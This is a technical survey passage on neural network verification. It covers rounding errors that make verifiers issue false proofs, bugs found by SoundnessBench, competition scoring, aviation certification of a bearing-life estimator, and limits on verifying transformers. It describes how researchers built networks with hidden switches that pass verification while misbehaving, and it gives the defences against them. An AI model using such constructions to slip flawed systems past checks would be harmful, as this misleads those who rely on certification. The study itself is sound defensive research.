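Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for near ties in two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns local robustness into a mixed-integer program and passes it to the solver Gurobi. Their search had three steps:

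1. They took a test image that MIPVerify had declared robust and darkened it until it only just passed. Multiplying the pixels by a factor smaller by 10⁻⁷ would have made it fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the image within the radius where the correct class had the smallest lead. By the verifier's calculation, this lead was still positive.
3. They changed patches of that image at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ and kept each change that reduced the lead, as computed by the software that actually runs the network.

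If the lead fell below zero, they had a counterexample to a property that the verifier had reported as proved. They tried this on 32 images for each network, using five methods that PyTorch provides for computing the convolutional layers. The table shows how many of the 32 images led to a counterexample.

| Method for convolutional layers | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
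| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of these successes. In the 238 unsuccessful cases, MIPVerify often ran out of time before finding an image close enough to a tie, so these cases are not evidence that the proofs were safe.

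These failures required carefully darkened images, so we can't infer much from them about how often a certificate for an ordinary test image is wrong. They do show that a complete verifier can be less reliable near a tie than an incomplete one. Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, on the digit images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 originals but for none of the darkened versions. Its bounds were too loose to settle such close cases, and this looseness served as an unintended safety margin.

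### Networks built to exploit rounding

Rounding errors matter much more if the person who supplies the network wants it to pass verification wrongly. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network for this purpose. It has one input x between 0 and 1, and ω stands for a very large weight:

A = ReLU(x − 0.5)
B = ReLU(1 − 3A)
C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1)
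y₁ = C, y₂ = ReLU(1 − 2C)

If x is at most 0.5, then A is 0, B is 1 and C is 1, so the scores are 1 and 0 and the network outputs class 1. If x is even slightly above 0.5, B falls below 1 and ωB − ω becomes a large negative number. C is then 0, and the network outputs class 2.

The researchers used 64-bit numbers and values of ω from 2⁵⁴ upwards. At that size, adding 1 to ω has no effect. A program that computes (ω + 1) − ω therefore gets C = 0 for every input, so the network appears to always choose class 2. When the network runs, the software adds the constant 1 last and gets the correct result.

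The researchers used MIPVerify to check whether all inputs from 0 to 1 have the same label as 0.75. They do not, but MIPVerify reported that they do with each of three solvers, for all 500 values tried in place of the 3 and all 17 values of ω. Because an inspector would notice a weight of 2⁵⁴, the researchers also spread it over 20 or 50 layers, which reduced the typical weight to about 6.5 or 2.1. MIPVerify was still wrong for more than 90% of these networks at the smallest ω, and for all of them at larger values.

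They then used the small network as a switch inside a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch makes the classifier add one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. This pixel is black in every image of the data set, so the test accuracy stayed at 98.11%. At a radius of 0.1, an attacker can brighten the pixel in any image, so every image has a counterexample. MIPVerify reported counterexamples or errors for only 4.38% of the test images, the same percentage as for the original classifier.

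In preliminary tests on the altered classifier, three other verifiers also produced false proofs. Neurify did so for all 1,000 images it examined, nnenum for 180 of 980, and RefinePoly for 33 of 980. RefinePoly builds on a method whose developers claim it accounts for rounding, but it also passes part of the problem to a solver that does not. Another verifier, ReluVal, was correct on the small network but could not process the classifier.

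Two standard attacks found the altered pixel behaviour in many images, so testing can expose a switch that verification misses. But both failed when the switch responded to a pattern of nine pixels instead of one.

Zombori and colleagues propose a simple defence against their own construction. The inspector changes every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which has practically no effect on ordinary networks. The two large weights then no longer cancel, so about half the time the switch stops working, and otherwise the verifier can usually detect it. When the switch still worked, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the images. Either outcome is acceptable if the inspector approves only the changed network, not the original. They expect that there are other attacks this defence would not stop.

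Incomplete verifiers are also vulnerable to constructed networks. Jia and Rinard built one in which the last neuron's largest possible value is zero in real arithmetic, while the rival score is fixed at 10⁻⁷. CROWN proved that the neuron never switches on. When the network ran, rounding raised the neuron's value above 10⁻⁷ and changed the label under all five methods of computing the layers. One cause is that verifiers often merge layers whose ReLUs are always on into a single affine map, whereas the running network computes them one at a time.

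Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would not solve the problem. Suppose a network contains the sum 256 + 1 − 256 and behaves normally when the result is 1. In real arithmetic the result is always 1, so a proof that the network is robust can be correct. Tests in 64-bit or 32-bit arithmetic also give 1. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, rounds 257 to 256, so a device that keeps its running sums in this format and adds from left to right gets 0. The supplier could make the network behave in any way when the result is 0, and that behaviour would appear only on such devices. The proof would not cover it, because the proof assumes real arithmetic.

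### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier can also produce false proofs because of ordinary programming mistakes. Such mistakes are hard to find because a false proof looks like a true one unless somebody has a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for all instances of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool found a counterexample, and the proofs were only later found to be unsound.

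In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created networks with known counterexamples. They generated random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers with random labels, and for half of them chose a point near the edge of the allowed region where the network should give the wrong label. They trained the networks to mislabel the chosen points by only a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else, including those from the previous 300 rounds of training. Without these earlier attacks in the training, learning to resist a new attack often destroyed resistance to previous ones.

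The researchers then attacked the finished networks with much stronger methods and discarded every planted counterexample these attacks found, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. They also kept the inputs without a planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

The benchmark exposed errors in three of the verifiers tested, all of them in earlier competition versions:

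| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh in place of ReLU | 10 |

Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT rely on a library called auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. In the benchmark's networks the window moved by a different distance, so the library produced wrong bounds without warning. Its developers corrected the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

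The pooling error also shows that agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake on the same networks because they shared the faulty code.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs. This is encouraging but limited evidence of soundness, since a tool that proves little has few chances to be wrong. On the networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT proved 25% of the properties without planted counterexamples, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN.

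The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with two networks and 60 instances. Another entry, ACT, contains a check that works without planted counterexamples. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the network's internal values with the bounds the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds proves that something is wrong, but the bounds can still be wrong if the check finds no such value.

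### Checking counterexamples

Counterexamples need checking too, and because of rounding, this takes more than running the network once. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the specification within a small tolerance, which Ladner and colleagues explain changes the problem. Suppose a network computes 2x and the property is that its output never exceeds 2 for x between 0 and 1. This is true, but if the organisers accept inputs slightly outside that range, x = 1.00001 gives 2.00002 and appears to refute it. One tool could then prove the property and another disprove it, with both answers counted as correct.

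In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs. They ran the network on each submitted input, using a fixed version of the standard program ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and could refute another tool's proof. If the output only came within 10⁻⁴ of violating the property, the counterexample was still valid and the tool that submitted it received full points, but it could not refute another tool's proof.

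The second category keeps tools from losing points over rounding differences, but it can also reward a wrong answer. If the property in the example were that the output never exceeds 2.00005, the input x = 1 would come within 0.00005 of a violation. A tool that submitted this input as a counterexample would receive full points, the same as a tool that correctly proved the property.

The first category still has borderline cases, because the reference program also rounds. Its output may violate a property that holds in real arithmetic, in which case a verifier with a correct proof would lose 150 points. Rounding can also hide a true violation. The organisers ran the check on the type of machine that each tool's developers had chosen, so two tools' counterexamples could be checked on different processors. Using one fixed program makes the verdicts reproducible, but another program or processor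 could still give a different verdict.

### A verifier written with an AI tool

Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, raises the question of how much to trust a verifier whose code few people have examined. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the field's methods, including zonotopes, star sets, adjustable linear bounds, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its developers describe the last of these as "maybe new".

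Vibecheck's second place is good evidence that it can solve many problems, but weaker evidence that its proofs are correct. A wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct ones earn, so a tool with many detected errors could not have come second. But a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the hardest instances, where one tool reports a proof and the others give no answer, the organisers have no way to check the proof.

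Even with the penalty, reporting "proved" raises the expected score whenever the probability of being right is above 15/16, or about 94%, and this is true even if every error is detected. An engineer who needs a proof for a safety case needs far more confidence than this.

People wrote α,β-CROWN and Marabou over many years, and both still had errors that the competition did not detect. Verifiers written by people therefore need checking too. With AI tools, a small team can now produce a complex verifier faster than anyone can review it. This makes it more useful to have methods that check a proof without relying on the program that found it.

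### Securing the theory and the program

Whether a verifier's answer holds for the running network depends on the verifier's mathematical rules, the code that applies them, the arithmetic in that code and the network's own arithmetic. Each existing safeguard covers only some of these.

Athavale and colleagues formalized the core results behind their soundness proof for TwoSafe in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. This is useful for differential verification, whose rules for pairs of ReLUs have many cases that are easy to get wrong. Someone has to write each step in a form Isabelle accepts, and a new kind of layer requires a new proof. The formalization covers the mathematical rules but not the program. TwoSafe uses propagation code from VeryDiff, which does not handle rounding rigorously, so a programming or rounding error could still produce a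 false result.

Proof certificates protect against errors in the program. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce them. The verifier records why no counterexample exists, and a much smaller program checks the record. An earlier example used a network whose output y is the absolute value of x, with x between −0.4 and 0.4, and asked whether y can reach 0.5. A certificate for the answer "no" would divide the problem into two cases:

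- If the first ReLU is on, y = x. Adding y ≥ 0.5 and −x ≥ −0.4 gives y − x ≥ 0.1, but y − x is 0.
- If it is off, y = −x. Adding y ≥ 0.5 and x ≥ −0.4 gives y + x ≥ 0.1, but y + x is 0.

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that each addition leads to a contradiction. It can do this with exact fractions, which would be far too slow for the original search. This check would have rejected the false proofs about the network with the weight ω, because ω + 1 − ω is exactly 1 when computed with fractions.

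The drawback is that the verifier must record a contradiction for every case. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network for one of the aircraft rules, so a certificate for each proof would contain a similar number of contradictions. Zhou and colleagues also point out that each proof-producing method is specific to one verifier and cannot check the others. The checker must also read the network file directly, because if it used the verifier's translation of the network, it could accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

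### Securing the arithmetic

Outward rounding protects the verifier's own calculations from rounding error. Whenever it computes a range, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so that the exact value always lies inside. For (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 in 32-bit floating-point numbers, the range for the sum is 100,000,000 to 100,000,008, and the range for the final result is 0 to 8, which contains the exact value, 1.

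PyRAT's developers claim that its results account for rounding, but in 2026 they limited the claim to calculations on an ordinary processor. Staying within that limit means giving up speed, because the fastest verifiers depend on graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025. In 2026 it ran on a machine that had one.

Even if a verifier rounds its bounds outward, they may not contain the running network's output. If the verifier computes (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 by subtracting first, nothing is rounded and its range contains only 1. A device that adds the 1 before subtracting loses it to rounding and gets 0, outside that range. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that verifier developers state which ways of running the network their proofs cover.

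An engineer can cover every order of summation with a standard error bound. For a sum of n terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, the bound is about 0.0006. For the sum with 100,000,000, the bound is about 24, which is so large that the result is meaningless.

The margin condition for compressed copies then applies to the running network too. Rounding cannot change its label if the proved margin is above 2ε, where ε now bounds the effect of rounding on each final score. This bound has to include errors carried forward from earlier layers, so it grows with depth and may exceed the margin in a large network. Requiring a somewhat larger radius or margin without calculating ε gives no guarantee.

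Another option is to make the computation exact. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding all values inside the network to multiples of one step size and all weights to multiples of another. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of the two step sizes multiplied together. If this combined step is more than twice the largest possible error in the computed sum, rounding that sum to the nearest multiple gives the exact result, whatever the order of addition. With both steps equal to 1/16, the combined step is 1/256, so the error must stay below 1/512, or about 0.002. Rounding the values and weights changes the network, so engineers have to establish its accuracy and robustness again.

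Without exact computation, a proof about execution applies only to the number format and algorithms that its error analysis covers. A software library update or a new processor can change the algorithm used for a layer without changing the weights. The operator must then show that the old error bound still holds or calculate a new one.

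## Aircraft maintenance: proofs in a certification case

A proof about a network, even one that accounts for rounding, is only part of the evidence an aviation authority needs before it approves a new function. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, published ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a report on where such proofs could fit into that evidence. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving properties of software and other systems, and learning assurance is EASA's term for the work that justifies confidence in a trained model. The report's example is a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last.

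### Estimating the remaining life of a bearing

The network takes a window of recent measurements from several sensors at successive time steps and outputs a single number, the bearing's estimated remaining useful life. With a reliable estimate, an airline can replace bearings when they are worn instead of on a fixed schedule. An estimate that is too low wastes a good bearing, and one that is too high can leave a worn bearing in service.

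According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimates are for maintenance on the ground, which limits the harm an error can do. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), which presents a different estimator for engines, explains that health monitoring can earn maintenance credit only for tasks that do not affect safety. The operator's authority also has to validate the algorithm. Collins also mentions a possible use in flight, to inform pilots about the condition of components, where an error could matter more.

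In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) offered the estimator as a public test problem for verifiers. The version in the VNN-COMP competition has three convolutional ReLU networks, each with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. For example, 20 measurements at each of 20 time steps would make 400 inputs.

### From requirements to properties

Engineers cannot write a formula for a bearing's true remaining life, but they know how an estimate should react to certain changes. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) expresses these expectations as mathematical properties. The competition uses three kinds of these properties.

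Robustness means that a disturbance in the sensor data changes the estimate only slightly. Let x₀ be a recorded window, f the network and t a tolerance in hours. Some inputs may vary by a fixed percentage while the rest keep their recorded values, and the property is

for all x in this region: |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ t.

Aviation engineers often call this kind of robustness "stability". In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) instead uses "robustness" to refer to inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers designed the system.

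Monotonicity means that signs of greater damage never raise the estimate. If v is a change in the readings that indicates more damage, a local version of the property is

for all s from 0 to 0.2: f(x₀ + s·v) ≤ f(x₀).

This version of the property still allows the estimate to rise as damage increases, because it compares each shifted estimate only with the one at x₀. Suppose the estimate is 100 hours at x₀, 80 hours after a 10% shift and 90 hours after a 20% shift. The property holds because both later estimates are below 100, yet the estimate rises by 10 hours between the two shifts. To rule this out, a verifier would have to compare every pair of shifts, which makes the property relational.

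The remaining kind, an "if-then" property, requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. It resembles the rules for ACAS Xu.

The original requirements apply to every window the network might receive. Kirov and colleagues replaced them with local properties around the windows in their test set. They left it to future work to determine how well these properties represent the original requirements. The local properties cover far fewer windows. The benchmark's robustness properties let only 2 to 16 of the 400 inputs vary, by 5% to 40%. At least 384 inputs must therefore equal the recorded values exactly, which will almost never happen on a new flight. The properties also don't cover a sensor that drifts throughout a window of 20 time steps, since the drift changes 20 inputs.

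If engineers choose the test windows at random, the local proofs can still support a statistical claim about new windows from the same source, as certified accuracy does for images. Each proof counts as one test result, but the test is more demanding than a single run of the network.

Kirov and colleagues checked the properties by combining abstract interpretation, the general technique behind bound propagation, with simulations to search for counterexamples.

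### What the verifiers found

EASA reports that the project demonstrated the use of formal methods to check stability, robustness and intended behaviour, with statistical techniques supporting them, for example by assessing data quality. It also concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger models.

Tool performance no longer limits verification for networks of this size. In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 instances of the Collins benchmark, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The time limit averaged just under six minutes per instance. One of the seven, nnenum, came eleventh overall in the main track, so the benchmark no longer separates strong tools from weaker ones.

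SobolBox, the tool that samples inputs instead of computing guaranteed bounds, found all 17 counterexamples but reported only one of the 45 true properties as holding. It did much better on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. An engineer who only wants to find violations in the bearing network could therefore use SobolBox instead of a verifier, but would have no good evidence that the other properties hold.

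A script generates the local properties around randomly chosen test windows, with disturbances as large as 40%, so the 17 counterexamples do not mean that the network fails in 27% of cases. Ladner and colleagues do not report which kinds of property failed. In a real project, engineers would have to examine each counterexample, because the network may be at fault, the tolerance may be too strict, or the disturbance may be one that no working sensor would produce.

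### A chain of claims and evidence

Ordinary avionics software has to pass tests that exercise all of its code, and engineers must trace each part of the code to a requirement. Cofer explains that neither check is useful for a neural network, because a few inputs can exercise all of the code and no individual weight or neuron corresponds to a requirement. Developers therefore need other evidence that training has not introduced unintended behaviour.

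An assurance argument organises such evidence. It starts from the claim that matters, divides it into smaller claims, and continues until evidence can support each one directly. For the bearing estimator, the main claim could be that an airline can safely leave a bearing in place while its estimate is at least 50 flight hours. It might depend on six smaller claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | Place of a proof |
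|---|---|---|
| 1. The 50-hour rule leaves enough time to replace the bearing | Engineering judgement | None |
| 2. The data represent bearings and flights in service | Statistics and expert judgement | None |
| 3. The trained network rarely overestimates by much | Tests on bearings not used in training | None |
| 4. Sensor errors change the estimate only slightly | Robustness proofs around recorded windows | Proves each local property; sampling extends the result to new windows |
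| 5. The implemented network gives nearly the same estimates | Equivalence proof and tests on the device | Bounds the difference between the two networks |
| 6. Conditions in service stay within those in the data | Monitoring and inspection of removed bearings | None |

Some invented numbers show how the pieces combine. Suppose the implemented network estimates 50 hours:

1. An equivalence proof shows that the implemented and trained networks differ by at most 2 hours. The trained network would therefore estimate at least 48 hours from the same readings.
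2. Robustness proofs show that sensor errors raise the estimate by at most 8 hours. With exact readings, the estimate would be at least 40 hours.
3. In tests, the network overestimated the remaining life by more than 30 hours in only 1% of windows with similar estimates. The bearing therefore has at least 10 hours left, with a probability of about 99%.

The final probability comes entirely from testing. If the proofs had shown that sensor errors and implementation had no effect, the guaranteed life would be 20 hours instead of 10, but the 1% would remain. The 99% also depends on claim 2, because the test result provides little evidence about a type of wear that is missing from the data.

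Even the steps with proofs rely on judgement. Someone has to establish from the sensors' specifications and service records that real errors stay within the range the proof covers. The 8-hour bound also has to hold for new windows, which depends on the sampling argument.

The US Federal Aviation Administration explored a similar structure in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023). The structure is based on three "overarching properties": the developers defined the intended behaviour correctly, the system behaves as defined, and nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect on safety. A proof mainly supports the second property.

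### From the trained to the implemented network

Differential verification could contribute to Claim 5. After training, engineers convert the network to run on the target device and may round its weights or replace some operations. The trained network can then serve as the reference for the converted one. Since the output is a quantity, the natural property to verify is ε-equivalence, with ε measured in hours.

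Cofer's outline of the planned aviation standard on machine learning requires the developer to show that the implementation "preserves properties of trained model". It lists checks of requirements, performance, robustness on the target hardware and compatibility with it, but does not mention equivalence. EASA's summary of ForMuLA does not mention it either, although Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite EASA's guidance among the texts that advocate formal methods for verifying the inference model, the version of the network that runs on the device.

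Preserving properties and proving equivalence are different goals. Robustness carries over to an ε-equivalent copy if the tolerance grows by 2ε, just as it does for a classifier's scores. Monotonicity carries over less well. Suppose greater damage changes the readings from x₀ to x, and the trained network f satisfies f(x) ≤ f(x₀). For the implemented network g,

g(x) ≤ f(x) + ε ≤ f(x₀) + ε ≤ g(x₀) + 2ε.

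With ε = 2 hours, greater damage could therefore raise the implemented network's estimate by up to 4 hours. If the requirement allows no increase, engineers have to verify the implemented network itself. For networks as small as those in the Collins benchmark, verifying it directly may be simpler than proving equivalence, provided the tool can handle the rounded version.

An equivalence proof is more useful for evidence that is expensive to collect again. If engineers have tested the trained network on many worn bearings, a proof that covers the test windows shows that the implemented network's error on each window differs from the trained network's by at most ε. They do not need to repeat the tests to know this. A proof for every possible window would be more useful still, but it is probably infeasible with 400 to 800 inputs. Even for digit classifiers, the equivalence proofs covered only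 limited changes to chosen images.

For very simple systems, engineers can compare two versions by running both on every possible combination of inputs. Five inputs with 20 levels each give 3.2 million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. With 400 inputs, checking every combination is impossible. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concerns full agreement between a network and a given policy over a complete grid of inputs. It reports that researchers have not yet applied formal verification to that task.

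### The rules in late 2026

Aviation authorities already accept formal proof for ordinary software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard, lets developers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. None of the main texts on machine learning requires formal proof for an aircraft's neural network, but they differ in how they treat it.

EASA's concept papers give non-binding guidance on learning assurance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* summarises them as asking applicants to provide measurable bounds on how well a model generalises, verify it against a formal specification, and show that it is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain. A formal specification does not by itself require a proof, because engineers can also test against it. EASA says the ForMuLA project identified some formal methods as efficient means of compliance with these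 objectives. EASA therefore accepts formal methods in principle, but the ForMuLA report deliberately recommends no particular method or tool.

The concept papers are now leading to formal rules. EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to a notice from the Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, guidance and "acceptable means of compliance". These means are recognised ways to meet a requirement, but applicants may propose others, so formal proof would remain optional even if the final text listed it. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) presented NPA 2025-07 and a third issue of the concept paper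 to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. Both documents were still proposals.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing the planned industry standard, so it has two numbers, ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Cofer's 2023 outline required developers to verify generalisation, stability and robustness, but did not prescribe formal proof as the method. SAE's number was then AS6983, where AS stands for "aerospace standard"; ARP stands for "aerospace recommended practice". EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, while EUROCAE's website listed 31 December 2026. Aviation authorities would still have to recognise the published document before it became binding.

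ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to select and apply formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The standard is voluntary, and a developer who follows it still has to choose which property to prove and how large a disturbance to allow.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It names adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, and mentions backup systems as a way to achieve robustness. It does not mention formal proof. A developer could submit a proof of local robustness as evidence, but it would cover only a small part of what the article requires.

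The article does not apply directly to aircraft, because the Act leaves aviation to separate legislation. Instead, Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to these requirements. An estimator used only for maintenance tasks that do not affect safety may not count as a safety component.

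An amendment has also moved the dates for the high-risk requirements, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

### Could provable properties crowd out more important ones?

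A developer who can prove robustness but not accuracy may spend too much effort on robustness, and a regulator may give the proof too much weight because it looks more certain than a test result. For example, a bearing estimator that always outputs 1,000 hours is perfectly robust and never raises its estimate when damage increases, but it also never warns of a failing bearing. An if-then property could expose this failure, but only if an engineer has specified which readings indicate a worn bearing.

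Pressure to obtain proofs could even make the estimator worse. The early signs of a crack may be small changes in a few measurements, and a network that satisfies a robustness property with a strict tolerance could not react strongly to them. Certified training, which optimizes a network for provable robustness, can considerably reduce the accuracy of image classifiers.

Choosing a model that is easier to analyse does not solve the problem. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* proposes a model with a simple structure and lists four properties that a solver could prove, including monotonicity, but nobody has run a solver on them. One property concerns the model's response when estimated damage reaches its final stage, though the paper acknowledges that it offers no protection against a failure the model does not detect.

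Formal analysis can also reveal important faults that nobody had planned to test for. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. It showed that the aircraft always turned away, as intended, from an intruder flying in the same direction at a dangerously close distance, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. This result is useful safety evidence even though the network failed to satisfy the property.

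*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) raises different objections to formal verification as a basis for certification. It calls the method intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons and notes that verification requires full access to the weights. The size limit is too pessimistic as a general rule, since tools in the 2026 competition proved properties of much larger networks, although mostly for small input regions. The need for access to the weights is a problem for an outside auditor, but less so for a manufacturer that trains its own network and must submit evidence to an authority.

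How much effort to put into a proof depends on what happens if the network fails. For software whose failure has only minor effects, Cofer suggested treating the network as a black box and testing it against its requirements. A bearing estimator used only on the ground might then need no proof. For functions whose failure could be catastrophic, he would initially allow only simple networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs. Their developers would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Cofer did not expect complex networks, such as those that process camera images, to meet these conditions yet.

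## Large language models: what can be proved

Large language models are the opposite extreme from the simple networks that Cofer would allow in the most critical aircraft functions. Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. Its nearest equivalents in VNN-COMP 2026 are two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and sentence classifiers with about 4,000. Mistral's model is about 14 million times the size of the larger vision transformer.

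Nearly all large language models use a network design called the transformer. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Successive layers pass information between the tokens, and the last layer computes a score for every token that could come next. A vision transformer processes patches of an image in a similar way and outputs a label.

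### Small transformers in the competition

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved local robustness in 123 of 200 instances (61.5%) on the vision transformers and left the rest undecided. The radius was only one grey level. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers had reduced the networks to two or three layers and replaced layer normalization, a standard operation, with a simpler one. These networks label only about 60% of unperturbed images correctly.

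Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, but this result is doubtful. The benchmark's designers removed most images with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks. On the cifar100 image networks, it proved 35 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Marabou's perfect result on vision transformers in 2023 also turned out to be unsound.

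Size alone does not explain the difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGG16, which has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, although some of those instances allowed only a single pixel to change.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A ReLU layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights. Transformers also use attention, which multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. To compute the output for one token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of each token it can attend to, which gives a score for each key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the corresponding values.

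Suppose a query and a key each consist of one number and depend on the same input u, which lies between −1 and 1:

query = 1 + 0.5u, key = 1 − 0.5u.

Their product is 1 − 0.25u², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the range of each factor, 0.5 to 1.5, so it puts the product between 0.25 and 2.25, a range eight times as wide. If there is one other token, with a score of 0, the true attention weight lies between 0.68 and 0.73, while the wider range gives 0.56 to 0.90. The next layer computes new queries and keys from the result and multiplies the errors again.

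An ordinary zonotope cannot represent u², so it has to replace that term with a new independent variable. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use polynomial zonotopes, which keep the term and can cancel it later. They also use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. In one of their examples, three weights lie in these ranges:

| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
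|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A tool that used only the ranges could not prove that A receives the most attention, because A and B could both have a weight of 0.5. But the weights sum to 1, and A has at least 0.5 and C at least 0.2. B therefore has at most 0.3, so A leads by at least 0.2.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds exact bounds on a softmax-weighted average when each score has a known range. The average is largest when every token whose value is above it has its highest possible score and every other token has its lowest. We can therefore find the maximum by sorting the tokens by value and trying each cut-off. With 100 tokens, this takes 99 trials, rather than one for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of high and low scores. This makes the bounds exact for one step of attention, but the errors from the other steps remain.

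### Meaning has no radius

Even with tighter bounds, it would still be unclear which texts a proof should cover. A small change to every pixel of an image usually leaves the object recognizable, but text has no similar measure of distance. Adding "not" can reverse a medical instruction, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on who asks and what they already know.

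Text generation adds a further difficulty because a language model chooses one token at a time, adds it to the text and runs again on the result. A proof about the next token therefore covers only one step. If a small change to the prompt alters the first token of the answer, every later step receives a different input. The number of possible answers is also very large. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens.

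### Certificates for changes in wording

The sentence classifiers in the competition show one way to turn "same meaning" into a specification. One detects when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical queries. A separate language model converts each sentence into an embedding, and the classifier receives only 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated variants of each sentence with spelling changes, word changes and paraphrases, then found the smallest box containing all their embeddings. The specification requires the classifier to give the right label everywhere in the box.

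α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Neither kind of result says much about real sentences. As with the boxes for jets, much of each box matches no real input, so a counterexample may not correspond to any text. A proof covers the variants used to draw the box, but an engineer could check those by simply running the classifier on them. It covers a new paraphrase only if the embedding happens to fall inside the box, and the model that computes the embedding is outside the proof.

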